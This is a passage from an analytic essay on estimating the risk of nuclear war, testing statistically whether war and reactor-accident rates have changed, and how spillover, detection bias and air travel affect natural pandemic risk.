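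Hellman used 10% to 50% again for the last term, partly to avoid seeming alarmist. Kennedy may have meant full-scale war, in which case the last term is unnecessary and the result is 0.2% to 1%. The top of the published range is 25 times the bottom, entirely because of the two terms Hellman set by judgment.

Hellman calls the estimate a lower bound because it leaves out every cause of war except a Cuban crisis. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he puts the total risk at roughly 1% a year. He defends using a constant rate, though he thinks the worst month of 1962 probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. Because nobody can tell when the next such month will come, he spreads the risk evenly over future years. This works only if severe crises remain about as frequent as they have been.

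### False alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a different route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires in response. In the American system, operators investigate when one type of sensor indicates a possible attack. If a second type of sensor supports the indication, officers hold a threat assessment conference. They alert the president only if they have high confidence in the alarm.

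From 1977 to 1983, the years covered by public data, the United States had 43 to 255 alarms a year at the lowest level and either none or two at the middle level. Barrett and colleagues assumed that these rates still held three decades later and that Russia's system worked in much the same way. They took the chance of a crisis from Hellman's work and assumed that both countries would act on less evidence during a crisis. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing inputs at random from the ranges they considered credible. The median result was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%.

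Alarm rates come from historical counts, but applying them to the present requires judgment. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that alarms had become less frequent, the estimated risk fell less than the number of alarms did. They had effectively no cases in which a middle-level alarm had reached the highest level, so they had to estimate the chance of this from the alarms that went no further. If every probability is treated as equally likely at the start, the average estimate after n such alarms is 1/(n + 2). Fewer alarms therefore provide less evidence that officers stop them from escalating, which raises the estimated danger of each one.

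A simplified calculation for calm periods shows how strong this effect can be. At the average rate of 0.86 a year, there are about 32 middle-level alarms in 37 years. The estimated chance that one of these alarms reaches the highest level is then 1/34, which gives a rate of 2.5% a year for highest-level alarms. With half as many middle-level alarms, the chance is 1/18 and the rate is 2.4%. The estimated rate depends mostly on the length of the quiet period, much as 0.5/T does, and hardly at all on the number of middle-level alarms.

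The estimate depends more on whether leaders would believe an alarm outside a crisis. If they never would, the median falls from 0.9% to 0.3%. Modelling the steps still has an advantage over counting wars, because an analyst can change one step and see how the estimate changes. For example, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the median would also fall to 0.3%.

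### Two estimates of Cold War luck

In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) estimates how likely nuclear war was during the Cold War using Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For the Cuban crisis, he gives Kennedy's and Bundy's opinions equal weight to get a starting probability of 21%, then lowers it to 11.5% because the crisis ended peacefully. He assumes that the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as Cuba and, after allowing for their peaceful outcomes too, puts the chance of war from all of them at 14%.

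For accidents, Lundgren started with a published list of 20 mishaps and estimated how many there had been on both sides. He weighted false alarms that could have led to a launch on warning five times as heavily as an ordinary mishap during a crisis. He counted Petrov's false alarm of 1983 as the one case in which the command system was mistaken. From these inputs, he estimated a 35% chance that a mishap would have caused a nuclear war during the Cold War.

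Lundgren puts the chance of nuclear war from crises and mishaps at 44% over 44 years, or 1.3% a year. Including crises and mishaps that could have happened but didn't, and a conventional world war that turns nuclear, raises his estimate to 61%, or 2.1% a year. Some of his inputs are historical counts, such as the two general wars between great powers that began between 1855 and 1945, but most of the weights are judgments. When he halved or doubled seven of the weights, the 44% estimate ranged from 7% to 91%.

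These estimates are for the Cold War, so using them today requires a further adjustment. Lundgren's calculations include one for launch doctrine. He estimates that the chance of war by mishap would have been 71% if both sides had been ready to launch on warning throughout the Cold War, and 18% if neither had ever been ready to do so. The yearly hazard is about six times higher in the first case. That ratio follows largely from the weights he chose, since no war has ever started this way.

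Graves built a simpler model from two incidents, the Cuban crisis and the 1983 false alarm. One such incident in the 57 years after 1962 gives a rate of 1/57 a year. He judged that a similar incident would have a 30% to 60% chance of causing nuclear war, and he reported an 11% chance of war in the next 40 years. But multiplying 1/57 by his average chance of 44% gives about 0.8% a year, or 27% over 40 years, so the 11% must depend on something besides these two inputs.

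Hellman, Lundgren and Graves all cite Kennedy's remark about the odds of war. Their estimates are therefore less independent than they look.

### Assuming that the hazard declines

In 1989 Rudolf Avenhaus and colleagues took a more theoretical approach. Their model, as Baum and colleagues describe it, has the probability of war fall by a fixed amount each year. A constant hazard makes war certain eventually, but if the hazard falls fast enough, the total probability of war over all future time can stay below 1.

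The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard falls by a fixed proportion each year, so that λ(t) = λ₀exp(−δt). The area under this curve, from now to the end of time, is λ₀/δ, and the chance that a war ever happens is

P = 1 − exp(−λ₀/δ)

If the hazard is 1% a year now and falls at a rate of 2% a year, the area under the hazard curve is 0.5 and the chance that war ever occurs is 39%. If it falls at 5% a year, the chance is 18%, and at 0.5% a year it is 86%. If the hazard instead falls by a fixed 0.01 percentage points each year, it reaches zero in a century, and the chance of war is again 39%.

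With a slower decline, war may still be certain eventually. The area under the hazard curve grows without limit if the hazard levels off at 0.1% a year or falls only in proportion to 1/t. A falling estimate also doesn't necessarily mean that the hazard is falling. If another century passes without nuclear war, 0.5/T will drop from 0.65% to 0.28% even if the true hazard never changes.

Estimators who assume a declining risk need a mechanism that keeps reducing it faster than new dangers add to it. One candidate is better warning equipment, which Baum and colleagues expect to make war from technical faults less likely if states buy wisely. Another is learning, since Lundgren assumed, when he imagined the Cold War lasting another 22 years, that both sides would have learned to avoid launch-on-warning mishaps outside crises. But Graves argues that nuclear weapons are still spreading, so any model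 with a constant or declining risk is probably wrong. The historical record does not determine the rate of decline, and small changes to that rate greatly change the estimate. A decline over a few decades is much easier to defend than one that never stops.

### Averaging history and opinion

Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, a 2019 report by Luisa Rodriguez, combines several kinds of evidence to estimate a 1.1% chance per year of any nuclear war. A plain average of four of its inputs gives the same figure: the base rate of 1.4%, 0.39% and 2.2% from two expert surveys, and 0.40% from superforecasters, people selected for accurate records on short-range questions. For nuclear war between the United States and Russia, Rodriguez gives 0.38%, the average of Barrett and colleagues' 0.9%, a survey's 0.24% and the superforecasters' 0.01%.

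Rodriguez's average gives every input the same weight, including the base rate, even though she had just explained why it is a poor guide. The survey respondents also know the history behind the base rate, so the average partly counts it twice. Nearly four-fifths of the estimate for the United States and Russia comes from Barrett and colleagues' model, which covers only wars that start by mistake. Rodriguez included it because she expected most of the risk to come from such wars.

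Commenters on the version Rethink Priorities posted to the Effective Altruism Forum questioned taking a simple average of inputs that differ by orders of magnitude. They suggested a geometric mean, or a similar average of the odds, so that the largest input doesn't dominate. A geometric mean of the same inputs gives about 0.8% for any nuclear war and 0.13% for one between the United States and Russia. Rodriguez acknowledges that formal Bayesian updating would be better, and warns that her figures look more precise than they are.

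| Estimate | Main counted inputs | Main judged inputs | Chance or rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | One war in 81 years | That 1945 resembles the present | 1.2% |
| Quiet period | 77 or 35 years without a war | Starting date, half an event | 0.65% or 1.4% |
| Seven rival pairs | Years since each pair formed | Which pairs count, their weights, half an event | 0.92% |
| Hellman, Cuban crises only | Three triggers and one crisis in 50 years | Chances of first use and of full-scale war | 0.02% to 0.5% |
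| Barrett and colleagues, false alarms only | American alarms, 1977 to 1983 | That the rates still hold, Russian alarms, leaders' responses | Median 0.9% |
| Lundgren, Cold War only | Known crises and mishaps, earlier great-power wars | Weights for crises and mishaps, chances of escalation | 1.3% or 2.1% |
| Declining hazard | None | Starting hazard, rate of decline | Depends on both |
| Rodriguez | One war in 74 years | Survey answers, forecasts, equal weights | 1.1% |

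All the published estimates in the table predate the 2025 India-Pakistan clash and the end of New START in 2026. Anyone who uses them now has to decide how much those events matter.

### How close were the near misses?

To connect near misses with the risk of war, Baum and colleagues divide the total rate of nuclear war into two parts:

λ = λ_T P_T + λ_F P_F

Here λ_T is the rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and λ_F is the rate at which a state wrongly believes that it is under nuclear attack. P_T and P_F are the corresponding chances that the state then launches. The researchers sort their 60 incidents into 14 routes to war and use them as evidence about the two rates. They did not estimate P_T or P_F because they thought this would take too much guesswork. Specialists disagree about how close past incidents came to nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues argued in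 2014 that many came quite close, while Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had since 1945.

Sometimes even the facts are in dispute. During the Cuban crisis, American ships forced a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo to the surface. By some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In other accounts, the submarine never came close to firing it. Hellman suggests that if the first version is true, a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would be used is around 25%, since one of the two officers wanted to use it. The chance was far lower if the second version is true.

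Near misses may also show that safeguards work. Rodriguez noticed that in many of the false alarms on Baum and colleagues' list, officials looked for other signs of an attack, found none and identified the fault. Suppose three independent checks stand between an alarm and a launch, and each misses one false alarm in ten. Of 1,000 false alarms, the first check will catch about 900, and on average one will lead to war. Those 900 are a sign that the system is working as intended. A false alarm that only the last check catches is much more worrying, but a list that counts both kinds as near misses doesn't distinguish between them.

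Petrov's alarm is hard to classify even on this scheme. He did stop it, but according to Lundgren he had no hard evidence that it was false, and he broke standard procedure by reporting it as a false alarm. Lundgren therefore counted the incident as a failure of the Soviet system. Without it, his estimate of the chance of war by mishap during the Cold War drops from 35% to 15%.

Secrecy makes the recent record harder to use. The public learned about the nuclear torpedoes of 1962 only in 2002. Baum and colleagues expect their list to include a larger share of American incidents than of other countries' incidents, because the United States is relatively open. Rodriguez cites Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can tell whether near misses have become more or less common, since some are still unknown. A shortage of known recent cases is therefore poor evidence that the danger has fallen.

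However, finding more secret incidents would not necessarily raise the estimate. Hellman's model uses a fixed chance of escalation, so doubling the number of crises doubles the risk. Barrett and colleagues instead estimate the chance that an alarm leads to war from past outcomes. Each newly discovered incident that did not lead to war lowers the estimated chance per incident, so the total risk may hardly change.

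## Can the record show that a hazard has changed?

Whether people adjust a base rate depends on whether they believe the hazard has changed. Data can show whether the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants has changed, because there have been more than a hundred serious accidents. Researchers have argued for years about whether data can show this for war between states. For nuclear war, there are far too few events to tell.

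### How many events it takes

In the invented example, a hazard falls from 2% to 0.5% a year halfway through an 80-year record. The total number of events has the same probability distribution as it would under a constant hazard with the same average, so only the timing of the events can reveal the change. If the record contains a single event, the probability that it falls in the first half is 0.8 under the falling hazard and 0.5 under the constant one. An event in the first half therefore favours the falling hazard by a ratio of only 1.6.

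A few more events help only a little. An analyst needs at least five to reject a constant hazard at the usual 5% level, and with exactly five, all must fall in the first half of the record. Even if the hazard fell by three-quarters halfway through the record, that would happen only about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large (a statistical power of 80%), the analyst needs about 16 events and has to know in advance which year to test.

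A long quiet period is also evidence about a hazard's rate. If events occur at a constant annual rate λ, the chance of t years without one is exp(−λt). This chance falls to 5% when λt is about 3, so rejecting a rate at the 5% level takes a quiet period about three times as long as the average time between events. Rejecting Baum and colleagues' base rate of 1.4% a year for nuclear war would take about 214 years without one, or until 2159 if the count starts in 1945. Even if the true rate were half as high, the chance of 214 years without a nuclear war would be only 22%, so a war would probably occur before anyone could show that the rate was below 1.4%.

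### A constant process with long lulls

Wars between states are common enough to give statisticians more data. No war since 1945 has been nearly as deadly as the Second World War, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the postwar period the "long peace". The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that a person's chance of dying violently has fallen greatly over the centuries.

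*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests whether the long peace could have happened by chance. It uses the Correlates of War, a standard database that lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist who studied war statistics in the mid-twentieth century. In it, wars begin at random at a constant average rate, about one every two years, and their sizes come from a fixed distribution.

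That distribution has a heavy tail. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the share with more than x deaths falls as x^(−0.53), so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. The exponent is almost the same as the one Wheatley and colleagues found for losses from reactor accidents.

Clauset kept the real starting years of the 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, with repeats allowed. This removes any trend in size. He did this many times and counted the large wars in each simulated history, defining a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The real history looks like this:

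| Period | Large wars | Average years between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 |

About 11% of the simulated histories included even a burst of violence like that of 1914 to 1939, and 62% included a period of 64 years with no more than five large wars. The long peace is therefore well within the normal variation of a process that never changes.

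The 62% is the chance of finding such a peaceful period anywhere in the record. Testing only the years after 1945 gives about 6%. That is the chance that five or fewer of the database's 38 wars from those years would be large if each had a one-in-four chance of being so, and it is close to the usual 5% standard for rejecting a constant process. But it overstates the evidence for a change if people chose 1945 because they already knew that the years before it were violent and the years after it were peaceful. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons gave a good reason to expect a change in 1945, whatever happened later, can put more weight on the 6%. The data don't show which test is more appropriate.

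The 38 wars after 1945 are too few for a powerful test. To reject a constant process at the 5% level, an analyst would need to find four or fewer large wars among them. If the share of wars that become large had halved after 1945, the chance of finding so few would be only 48%. If it had fallen by three-quarters, the chance would be 91%. This supports Clauset's statement that any change cannot have been dramatic, but not his stronger remark that the probability of a large war "appears to have remained constant". He acknowledges that his small sample weakens any test.

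Clauset estimates that, if the process generating wars is constant, there is a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million. This figure depends heavily on the tail of the distribution of war sizes. A simplified calculation using only his best-fitting exponent gives 37%, and raising or lowering the exponent by its standard error of 0.07 changes the result to 23% or 55%, respectively.

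Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last before it counted as evidence of a change. He simulated wars after 2003 at the historical rate and compared them with a more peaceful future in which large wars continued to occur once every 12.8 years. After about 100 years, 95% of the simulated histories contained more large wars than the peaceful future. With no large wars at all after 2003, reaching that point would have taken only a few decades less, and the war in Ukraine has already ruled that out.

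### Searching for a turning point

Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat objected that concluding war has not declined requires directly comparing the periods before and after a possible change. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, searched the same 95 wars Clauset used for a change-point, a year in which the distribution of war sizes switches from one form to another.

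In *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, Cunen and Hjort (2020) estimate when the distribution of wars changed. They fit one heavy-tailed distribution to the wars before each candidate year and another to the wars after it, then compare how well each split explains the data. The most likely change-point was 1950, when the Korean War began, but 1939 and 1965 were also likely. The analysis covers wars of every size in the database, while Clauset's test counts only the deadliest quarter. A change among ordinary wars could therefore produce a change-point even if the chance of the very worst wars stayed the same.

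Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for any number of change-points and did not assume a particular distribution. They first tested their methods on artificial data with a known change halfway through 600 events, and most of the methods failed. Only about a third of the change-points that the best method detected were within eight events of the real one. When the data contained no change, this method tended to report many false change-points, so they paired it with a more cautious method and trusted a change-point most when both found it.

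In the Correlates of War data, including civil and colonial wars, Fagan and colleagues found with both methods that the size of wars changed just before the First World War and just after the Second. They also found possible changes around the 1830s and in 1994. They used the dates of the wars only to put them in order, so their results cannot show whether wars have become less frequent.

Two change-points on either side of the world wars could mean that the years between them were unusually violent and that war has since returned to normal. The counts of large wars fit this reading, because their rate after 1940 was only about a fifth lower than before 1914. The average for the whole record is one large war every 7.5 years. An analyst should multiply that average by about 0.6 if the post-1940 rate is the right guide to the present, or use it as it is if the process never changed.

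### The reply from heavy tails

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb do not think the data show a decline. According to Fagan and colleagues, they applied extreme-value statistics to an unpublished dataset of conflicts from the year 60 to 2015 and found no evidence of a change in how often wars occurred or how large they were. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) uses the name "Pinker Problem" for a type of bad reasoning he calls "pseudo-empiricism".

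Heavy tails make it hard to show that war has declined. When the tail exponent is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, so the average size of past wars does not stabilize as the record gets longer. It drifts downward during quiet periods and jumps when a war is larger than any before it. Seventy years of small wars are therefore weak evidence about the size of the next huge one. But a record this short may not be enough to rule out a decline either.

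No war can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb recommend transforming the data to respect this limit. When Fagan and colleagues did this, most of their change-points stayed at the same dates. One exception, in the combined Correlates of War data, moved from 1913 to 1936.

The death tolls are also uncertain. Published totals for the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China run from 10 million to 70 million. Famine, disease and massacre probably caused most of these deaths, and the Correlates of War database gives about 111,000 battle deaths for the later part of the rebellion. Because so few events are this large, the choice of which deaths to count can affect whether a later period looks safer.

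### Dividing by population

World population has grown about eightfold since the early nineteenth century. A war that kills a million people today kills about an eighth as large a share of humanity as it would have then. Whether researchers find a decline often depends on whether they use total deaths or deaths per capita.

van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, did both for 570 civil and interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. The average war in his data killed about 80,000 people in battle, but only 9% of wars were above that average. For each possible turning point, he used the earlier wars to estimate the share of wars above various sizes, updated the estimate with the later wars, and calculated the probability that the share had fallen. Averaged across the sizes, this probability never rose above 37% with raw deaths. After dividing by world population, it passed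 66% in 1940 and peaked in 1947.

His method makes a decline harder to detect. The smallest size he tested is 1,000 deaths, which is also the minimum for entering the database. Its share therefore can't fall, and it adds a zero to the raw average. The updated estimate also includes the earlier wars, which pulls it back towards the old share. These choices make the 37% a weak argument against a decline.

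Other researchers measured risk per person and found a decline. In *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006) disputed an earlier finding that the risk of dying in battle had been roughly constant, which they attributed to irregularities in the Correlates of War figures. Using revised data for 1900 to 2002, they found that the risk fell significantly after the Second World War.

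Clauset argues against dividing the size of wars by world population when testing whether the process that causes wars has changed. Doing so assumes that everyone on Earth adds equally to the size of every war, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Because population has grown so much, dividing by it makes almost any series of wars appear to decline, even if the wars stay the same size. He similarly objects to counting wars per pair of countries, since the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of countries.

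Scaling war deaths by population is useful for estimating a typical person's risk of dying in battle, which may have fallen even if wars are as large as ever. But population growth by itself is no reason to lower the estimated chance of a war that kills 10 million people. Population does matter when estimating the chance of a war that kills 10% of humanity, because such a war would now have to kill more people. Neither calculation alone shows whether governments have become less likely to start such a war.

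### How wars become large

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied how yearly battle deaths changed within conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Each additional year of fighting carried about a 10% risk that the yearly death toll would at least double and a 1% risk that it would rise at least tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, but large wars between states were as likely to escalate further as to de-escalate.

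Clauset and colleagues simulated wars year by year to test whether escalation could explain their sizes. For each war, they drew a duration and a first-year death toll from the historical data, then multiplied the toll each year by a randomly chosen escalation factor from a real conflict. The simulation closely reproduced the sizes of civil wars, but without escalation it produced too few medium-sized ones.

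The researchers had much less data on wars between states. Only 18 of these wars lasted more than a year, which gave 97 yearly changes. To match the record closely, they used the factors from civil wars, made the first-year tolls 20 times larger and applied two factors per year. Escalation could explain the sizes of these wars, but the evidence is weaker than for civil wars because the match required these extra choices.

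This model makes the long peace easier to reconcile with an unchanging process, because random escalation under fixed rules can produce many small wars and a few enormous ones. But the yearly data begin in 1946, so they can't show whether wars escalated differently before then. They also include no war that turned nuclear, an escalation that could multiply the death toll within hours.

### Reactor accidents

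A change is much easier to see in the record of civil nuclear power. Wheatley and colleagues had data on 103 accidents that each cost more than $20 million, 44 from before 1980 and 59 from after. They also knew how many reactors were operating each year. Without that information, an improvement could go unnoticed, because if there are five times as many reactors and each is five times safer, the number of accidents per year stays the same.

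They divided each year's accidents by the number of reactors and fitted a curve of the form

λ(t) = exp(a + bt)

where λ(t) is the rate per reactor-year, a sets its starting level and a negative b means that it is falling. The fall was highly significant whether they started in 1970 or 1980. That fall is why a running average overstates the recent rate.

Wheatley and colleagues no longer found a significant fall in the accident rate when they started the curve after 1985. A simple average from 1990 gives 0.0034 accidents per reactor-year, above the 0.002 to 0.003 they recommend for 2014. Average rates also differ by up to a factor of three between regions, so the estimate still depends on the choice of reference class.

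There is much less evidence about the worst accidents. Wheatley and colleagues estimate a 50% chance of a loss at least as large as Fukushima's within 50 years, but they do so by extending a curve fitted to mostly smaller accidents. The record contains only one loss that large, so they can't test directly whether the chance of another has changed. They also can't infer this from a falling rate of $20 million accidents alone, because the distribution of accident sizes changed significantly around 1980.

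### Evidence from outside the record

Failing to detect a change is evidence that the rate is constant only if the test would probably have detected one. The chance of detecting a halving in the share of large wars was about even, and the chance is far lower for nuclear war. An analyst who assumes a constant rate because nobody has disproved it is therefore making a judgement, just as an analyst who adjusts the rate is.

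Clauset calls it a mystery that wars look so stable when population, technology and the number of states have changed so much. He suggests that peace in Europe may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, which would keep the world total steady even though the risk in each region had changed. He told Nautilus that a model that included where wars happen, who fights them and why might detect a real change sooner.

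Cunen and Hjort added outside evidence by counting how often the word "anti-war" appeared in millions of books, on the theory that changing attitudes had made wars smaller. The books alone suggested a change in 1962, and combining them with battle deaths moved the best estimate from 1950 to 1965. But combining them assumes that both series reflect the same change, and Cunen and Hjort had to decide how much weight to give the books. The date looked more certain when the books had equal weight than when they had one-fifth the weight, and Cunen and Hjort warn that the extra precision may be misleading.

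For the rarest events, outside evidence matters more than the record. In the invented example, someone who starts out 10% confident that the hazard fell should become only 15% confident after seeing one event in the first half, and someone who starts at 90% should move to about 94%. Both will still base their forecasts for the next 20 years mainly on what they already believed about weapons, doctrines and the causes of war.

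## How have travel, land use and medicine changed the risk of natural pandemics?

Researchers have more evidence about changes in pandemic risk than about changes in the risk of nuclear war, because they can count thousands of small outbreaks that might have grown. Before a natural pandemic can kill many people, a pathogen has to enter humans, usually from an animal, then spread locally, spread worldwide and prove deadly. The yearly rate of pandemics that kill at least a share x of humanity is

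λ(x) = E × L × W × D(x)

Here E is the number of new pathogens that enter humans each year, L is the chance that one of them spreads beyond its first few cases, W is the chance that it then spreads worldwide, and D(x) is the chance that a worldwide epidemic kills at least that share. Most published trends concern E, which is hard to count consistently across decades.

### How pathogens enter humans

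One of the most widely cited studies, *Global trends in emerging infectious diseases* (Jones, Patel and colleagues, 2008), found a clear rise in emerging disease events. It listed 335 from 1940 to 2004, each the first cluster of human cases of an emerging disease. According to *Global Emerging Pathogens, Poverty and Vulnerability*, the study's chart shows just over 20 events in the 1940s, close to 100 in the 1980s and close to 80 in the 1990s. The study links the 1980s peak largely to HIV, which left many people vulnerable to other infections. About 60% of the diseases came from animals, mostly wild ones, and events of every type were more likely in densely populated places.

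The list covers much more than possible pandemics. About a fifth of the events are drug-resistant strains, which Jones and colleagues counted separately. *Infectious disease emergence and global change* criticizes the list for including seven resistant forms of a single bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*.

*Global rise in human infectious disease outbreaks* (Smith, Goldberg and colleagues, 2014) counted outbreaks of old diseases as well as new ones. Its data cover 12,102 outbreaks of 215 diseases from 1980 to 2013, with more than 44 million cases. Both the number of outbreaks and the number of diseases causing them rose, even after adjustments for national wealth, press freedom, population and internet use. But salmonella caused the most outbreaks, and stomach viruses caused the most cases. Neither is a likely source of a deadly pandemic, so the number of outbreaks could rise without a change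 in the number of dangerous new pathogens.

*Historical trends demonstrate a pattern of increasingly frequent and severe spillover events* (Meadows, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) covers only a few dangerous viruses that pass from animals to people: Ebola and its relative Marburg, the first SARS virus, Nipah and Machupo. It reports 75 such spillovers from 1963 to 2019. The number of spillovers grew by about 5% a year and deaths by 8.7%. If those trends continued, these viruses would cause four times as many spillovers and 12 times as many deaths in 2050 as in 2020.

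The forecast for deaths depends heavily on the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013. When that epidemic is excluded, deaths grew by 5.1% a year, which would multiply them by about 4.5 rather than 12. Meadows and colleagues left out influenza and COVID-19. The viruses they included killed 17,232 people in 57 years, far fewer than any influenza pandemic of the twentieth century, so their trend is indirect evidence about the largest pandemics.

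Changes in land use can explain some of these spillovers. In Malaysia in 1998, bats contaminated fruit near pig farms, pigs ate it, and people caught Nipah virus from the pigs. The outbreak caused 265 cases of encephalitis and 105 deaths, according to *Emerging and re-emerging vector-borne and other zoonotic RNA viruses*.

There is less evidence for a general effect. The editorial *Disease Ecology and Biogeography* describes a study by Morand and Lajaunie that compared outbreaks from 1990 to 2016 with forest cover and oil-palm plantations. In the tropics, outbreaks of diseases carried by insects and ticks increased as forests shrank, while in temperate regions outbreaks increased as forests grew. Many other things changed over those years, so these associations don't show what caused the increases. *How to make predictions about future infectious disease risks* argues more broadly that most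 studies linking a disease to a driver rely on "a subjective interpretation of events".

Climate change may also bring new pathogens closer to people. *Climate change increases cross-species viral transmission risk* (Carlson et al., 2022) modelled how 3,139 mammal species might move by 2070 as the climate and land use change. It estimated that species meeting in new places would pass viruses to one another about 4,000 times, and that bats would account for most of this sharing. Keeping warming below 2°C would not reduce the number. Carbon Brief's *Climate change already raising risk of virus spread between mammals* reports a figure of at least 15,000 from the same study. Both figures count transmission between wild mammals, and the study did not estimate how many of these viruses would infect people.

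Warming can raise or lower the risk of disease. In research cited by *Paleopathology Meets Public Health*, higher temperatures raised the risk in 46.5% of the effects covered and lowered it in 22.6%. Tourism is another source of new contact. Kong (2026), in *Rising spillover risk*, describes the 2026 outbreak of Andes hantavirus on a cruise ship as a warning about travel to remote regions. A single outbreak shows that pathogens can spread this way, but it isn't enough to estimate how often they will.

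### How better detection looks like a rise

If events occur at a rate E(t) and people detect a share d(t) of them, the recorded rate is d(t)E(t). Better tests, more clinics and wider internet access increase d(t), so the recorded rate can rise even if the true rate stays the same.

Jones and colleagues corrected for this by counting the articles published each year in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. In effect, they found that the number of events per article had risen. The correction assumes that detection grows in proportion to the number of articles. If a new laboratory test lets researchers find more diseases for each article they publish, the correction is too small. But outbreaks also prompt researchers to write articles, which could make it too large. *Global Distribution of Outbreaks of Water-Associated Infectious Diseases* reports a strong correlation between outbreaks and publications,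 which could arise because more research detects more outbreaks or because outbreaks prompt more research.

Meadows and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by excluding the viruses that seemed most affected. They dropped viruses that caused at least 100 cases every year for five years, because reporting of common diseases has improved so much. They also dropped viruses spread by insects or ticks, and viruses with fewer than 50 recorded deaths, since doctors in earlier decades could easily have missed those deaths.

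These rules help, but doctors could still have missed early outbreaks of the viruses that remain. Growth of 5% a year means a 15-fold increase between 1963 and 2019. If the true rate was constant and people detected every spillover in 2019, they must have detected fewer than 7% in 1963. That is a low share, but nobody identified Ebola until 1976 or Nipah until the Malaysian outbreak, and doctors could have mistaken earlier cases for other diseases. A mixture of better detection and a true rise of less than 5% a year seems more plausible than either explanation alone.

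More elaborate statistics don't fully solve the problem. In *Distinguishing True Spillover Trends from Surveillance Bias in Detected Cases*, Gilbertson, Holmes and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on simulated data with a known trend. The methods could recover the trend's direction when the detection bias was simple. They failed when detection effort rose and fell, or when the same cause affected both disease and detection. A new road into a forest, for instance, could bring settlers closer to both bats and a clinic. All the methods could find a false rise when the true rate was stable. On 27 years of data on rabies in South African cattle, the methods all showed a decline, but their estimates of its size differed more than threefold.

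Detection also affects where diseases seem to emerge. *The anthropogenic fingerprint on emerging infectious diseases*, a 2026 analysis of 49,239 outbreak records, attributes the apparent hotspots mainly to differences in observation and reporting. In *Infectious Diseases and Their Outbreaks in Asia-Pacific*, countries that spent more on health recorded outbreaks of more diseases, probably because they were better at finding them.

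Other records show no rise. The World Health Organization (WHO) posted between 59 and 205 reports a year in its *Disease Outbreak News*, with no consistent trend over 25 years, according to *The World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*. The number of reports is an imperfect measure of outbreaks, because WHO staff choose what to post and one long epidemic can produce many reports. *Global distribution and health impact of infectious disease outbreaks, 1996–2023* counts 342 Ebola outbreaks in WHO reports, while Meadows and colleagues count 40 outbreaks of Ebola and Marburg combined over a period twice as long.

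Reviewers draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. *Pathogens and planetary change* (2025) accepts that better detection could explain at least part of the rise in spillovers, but concludes that the threat is growing everywhere. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) calls claims of more frequent and deadlier pandemics exaggerated, and notes that the case for more than $40 billion of proposed spending depends heavily on those claims. E has probably increased, if only because more people now live near more livestock and disturbed habitats, but the data don't show whether the increase is 20% or several hundred per cent.

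### Local spread

Most pathogens that enter humans don't spread widely. The typical outbreak has fewer than 100 cases, according to *Characteristics of the 100 largest modern zoonotic disease outbreaks*, although outbreaks with hundreds or thousands of cases happen regularly.

How far a pathogen spreads depends mainly on R, the average number of people each case infects. If R is below 1, every outbreak dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases for each introduction. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average outbreak from two cases to ten, and each extra case gives the pathogen another chance to adapt to humans. If R is above 1, in a standard simple model, a single case has a 1 − 1/R chance of starting a lasting epidemic, which is 33% when R is 1.5 and 50% when R is 2.

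Crowded cities tend to raise R, while clean water, isolation of patients and contact tracing lower it. R can also change during an epidemic. Cazelles and colleagues describe a wave of H1N1 influenza in Britain in the winter of 2010–11, even though relatively few people were still susceptible. Researchers suggested that the virus had adapted to humans, that cold weather had helped it spread, or both.

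A health service that finds outbreaks early can stop more of them from growing, so it will report more outbreaks but have fewer large ones. Smith and colleagues may have seen this effect. After they adjusted for internet use, cases as a share of the national population fell from 1990 onwards, which they credited to better prevention, control and treatment. Without that adjustment, the trend in cases was upward. But better detection would also lower the average outbreak size by adding small outbreaks that people once missed.

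### How air travel speeds up a pandemic

An infected person can now fly to almost any large city within a day or two, often before feeling ill. To see how much difference this makes, suppose the number of infectious people grows as I₀exp(rt), and each has a chance m per day of travelling abroad. The expected number of cases exported by time t is mI₀(exp(rt) − 1)/r. This reaches 1 when

t = (1/r) ln(1 + r/(mI₀))

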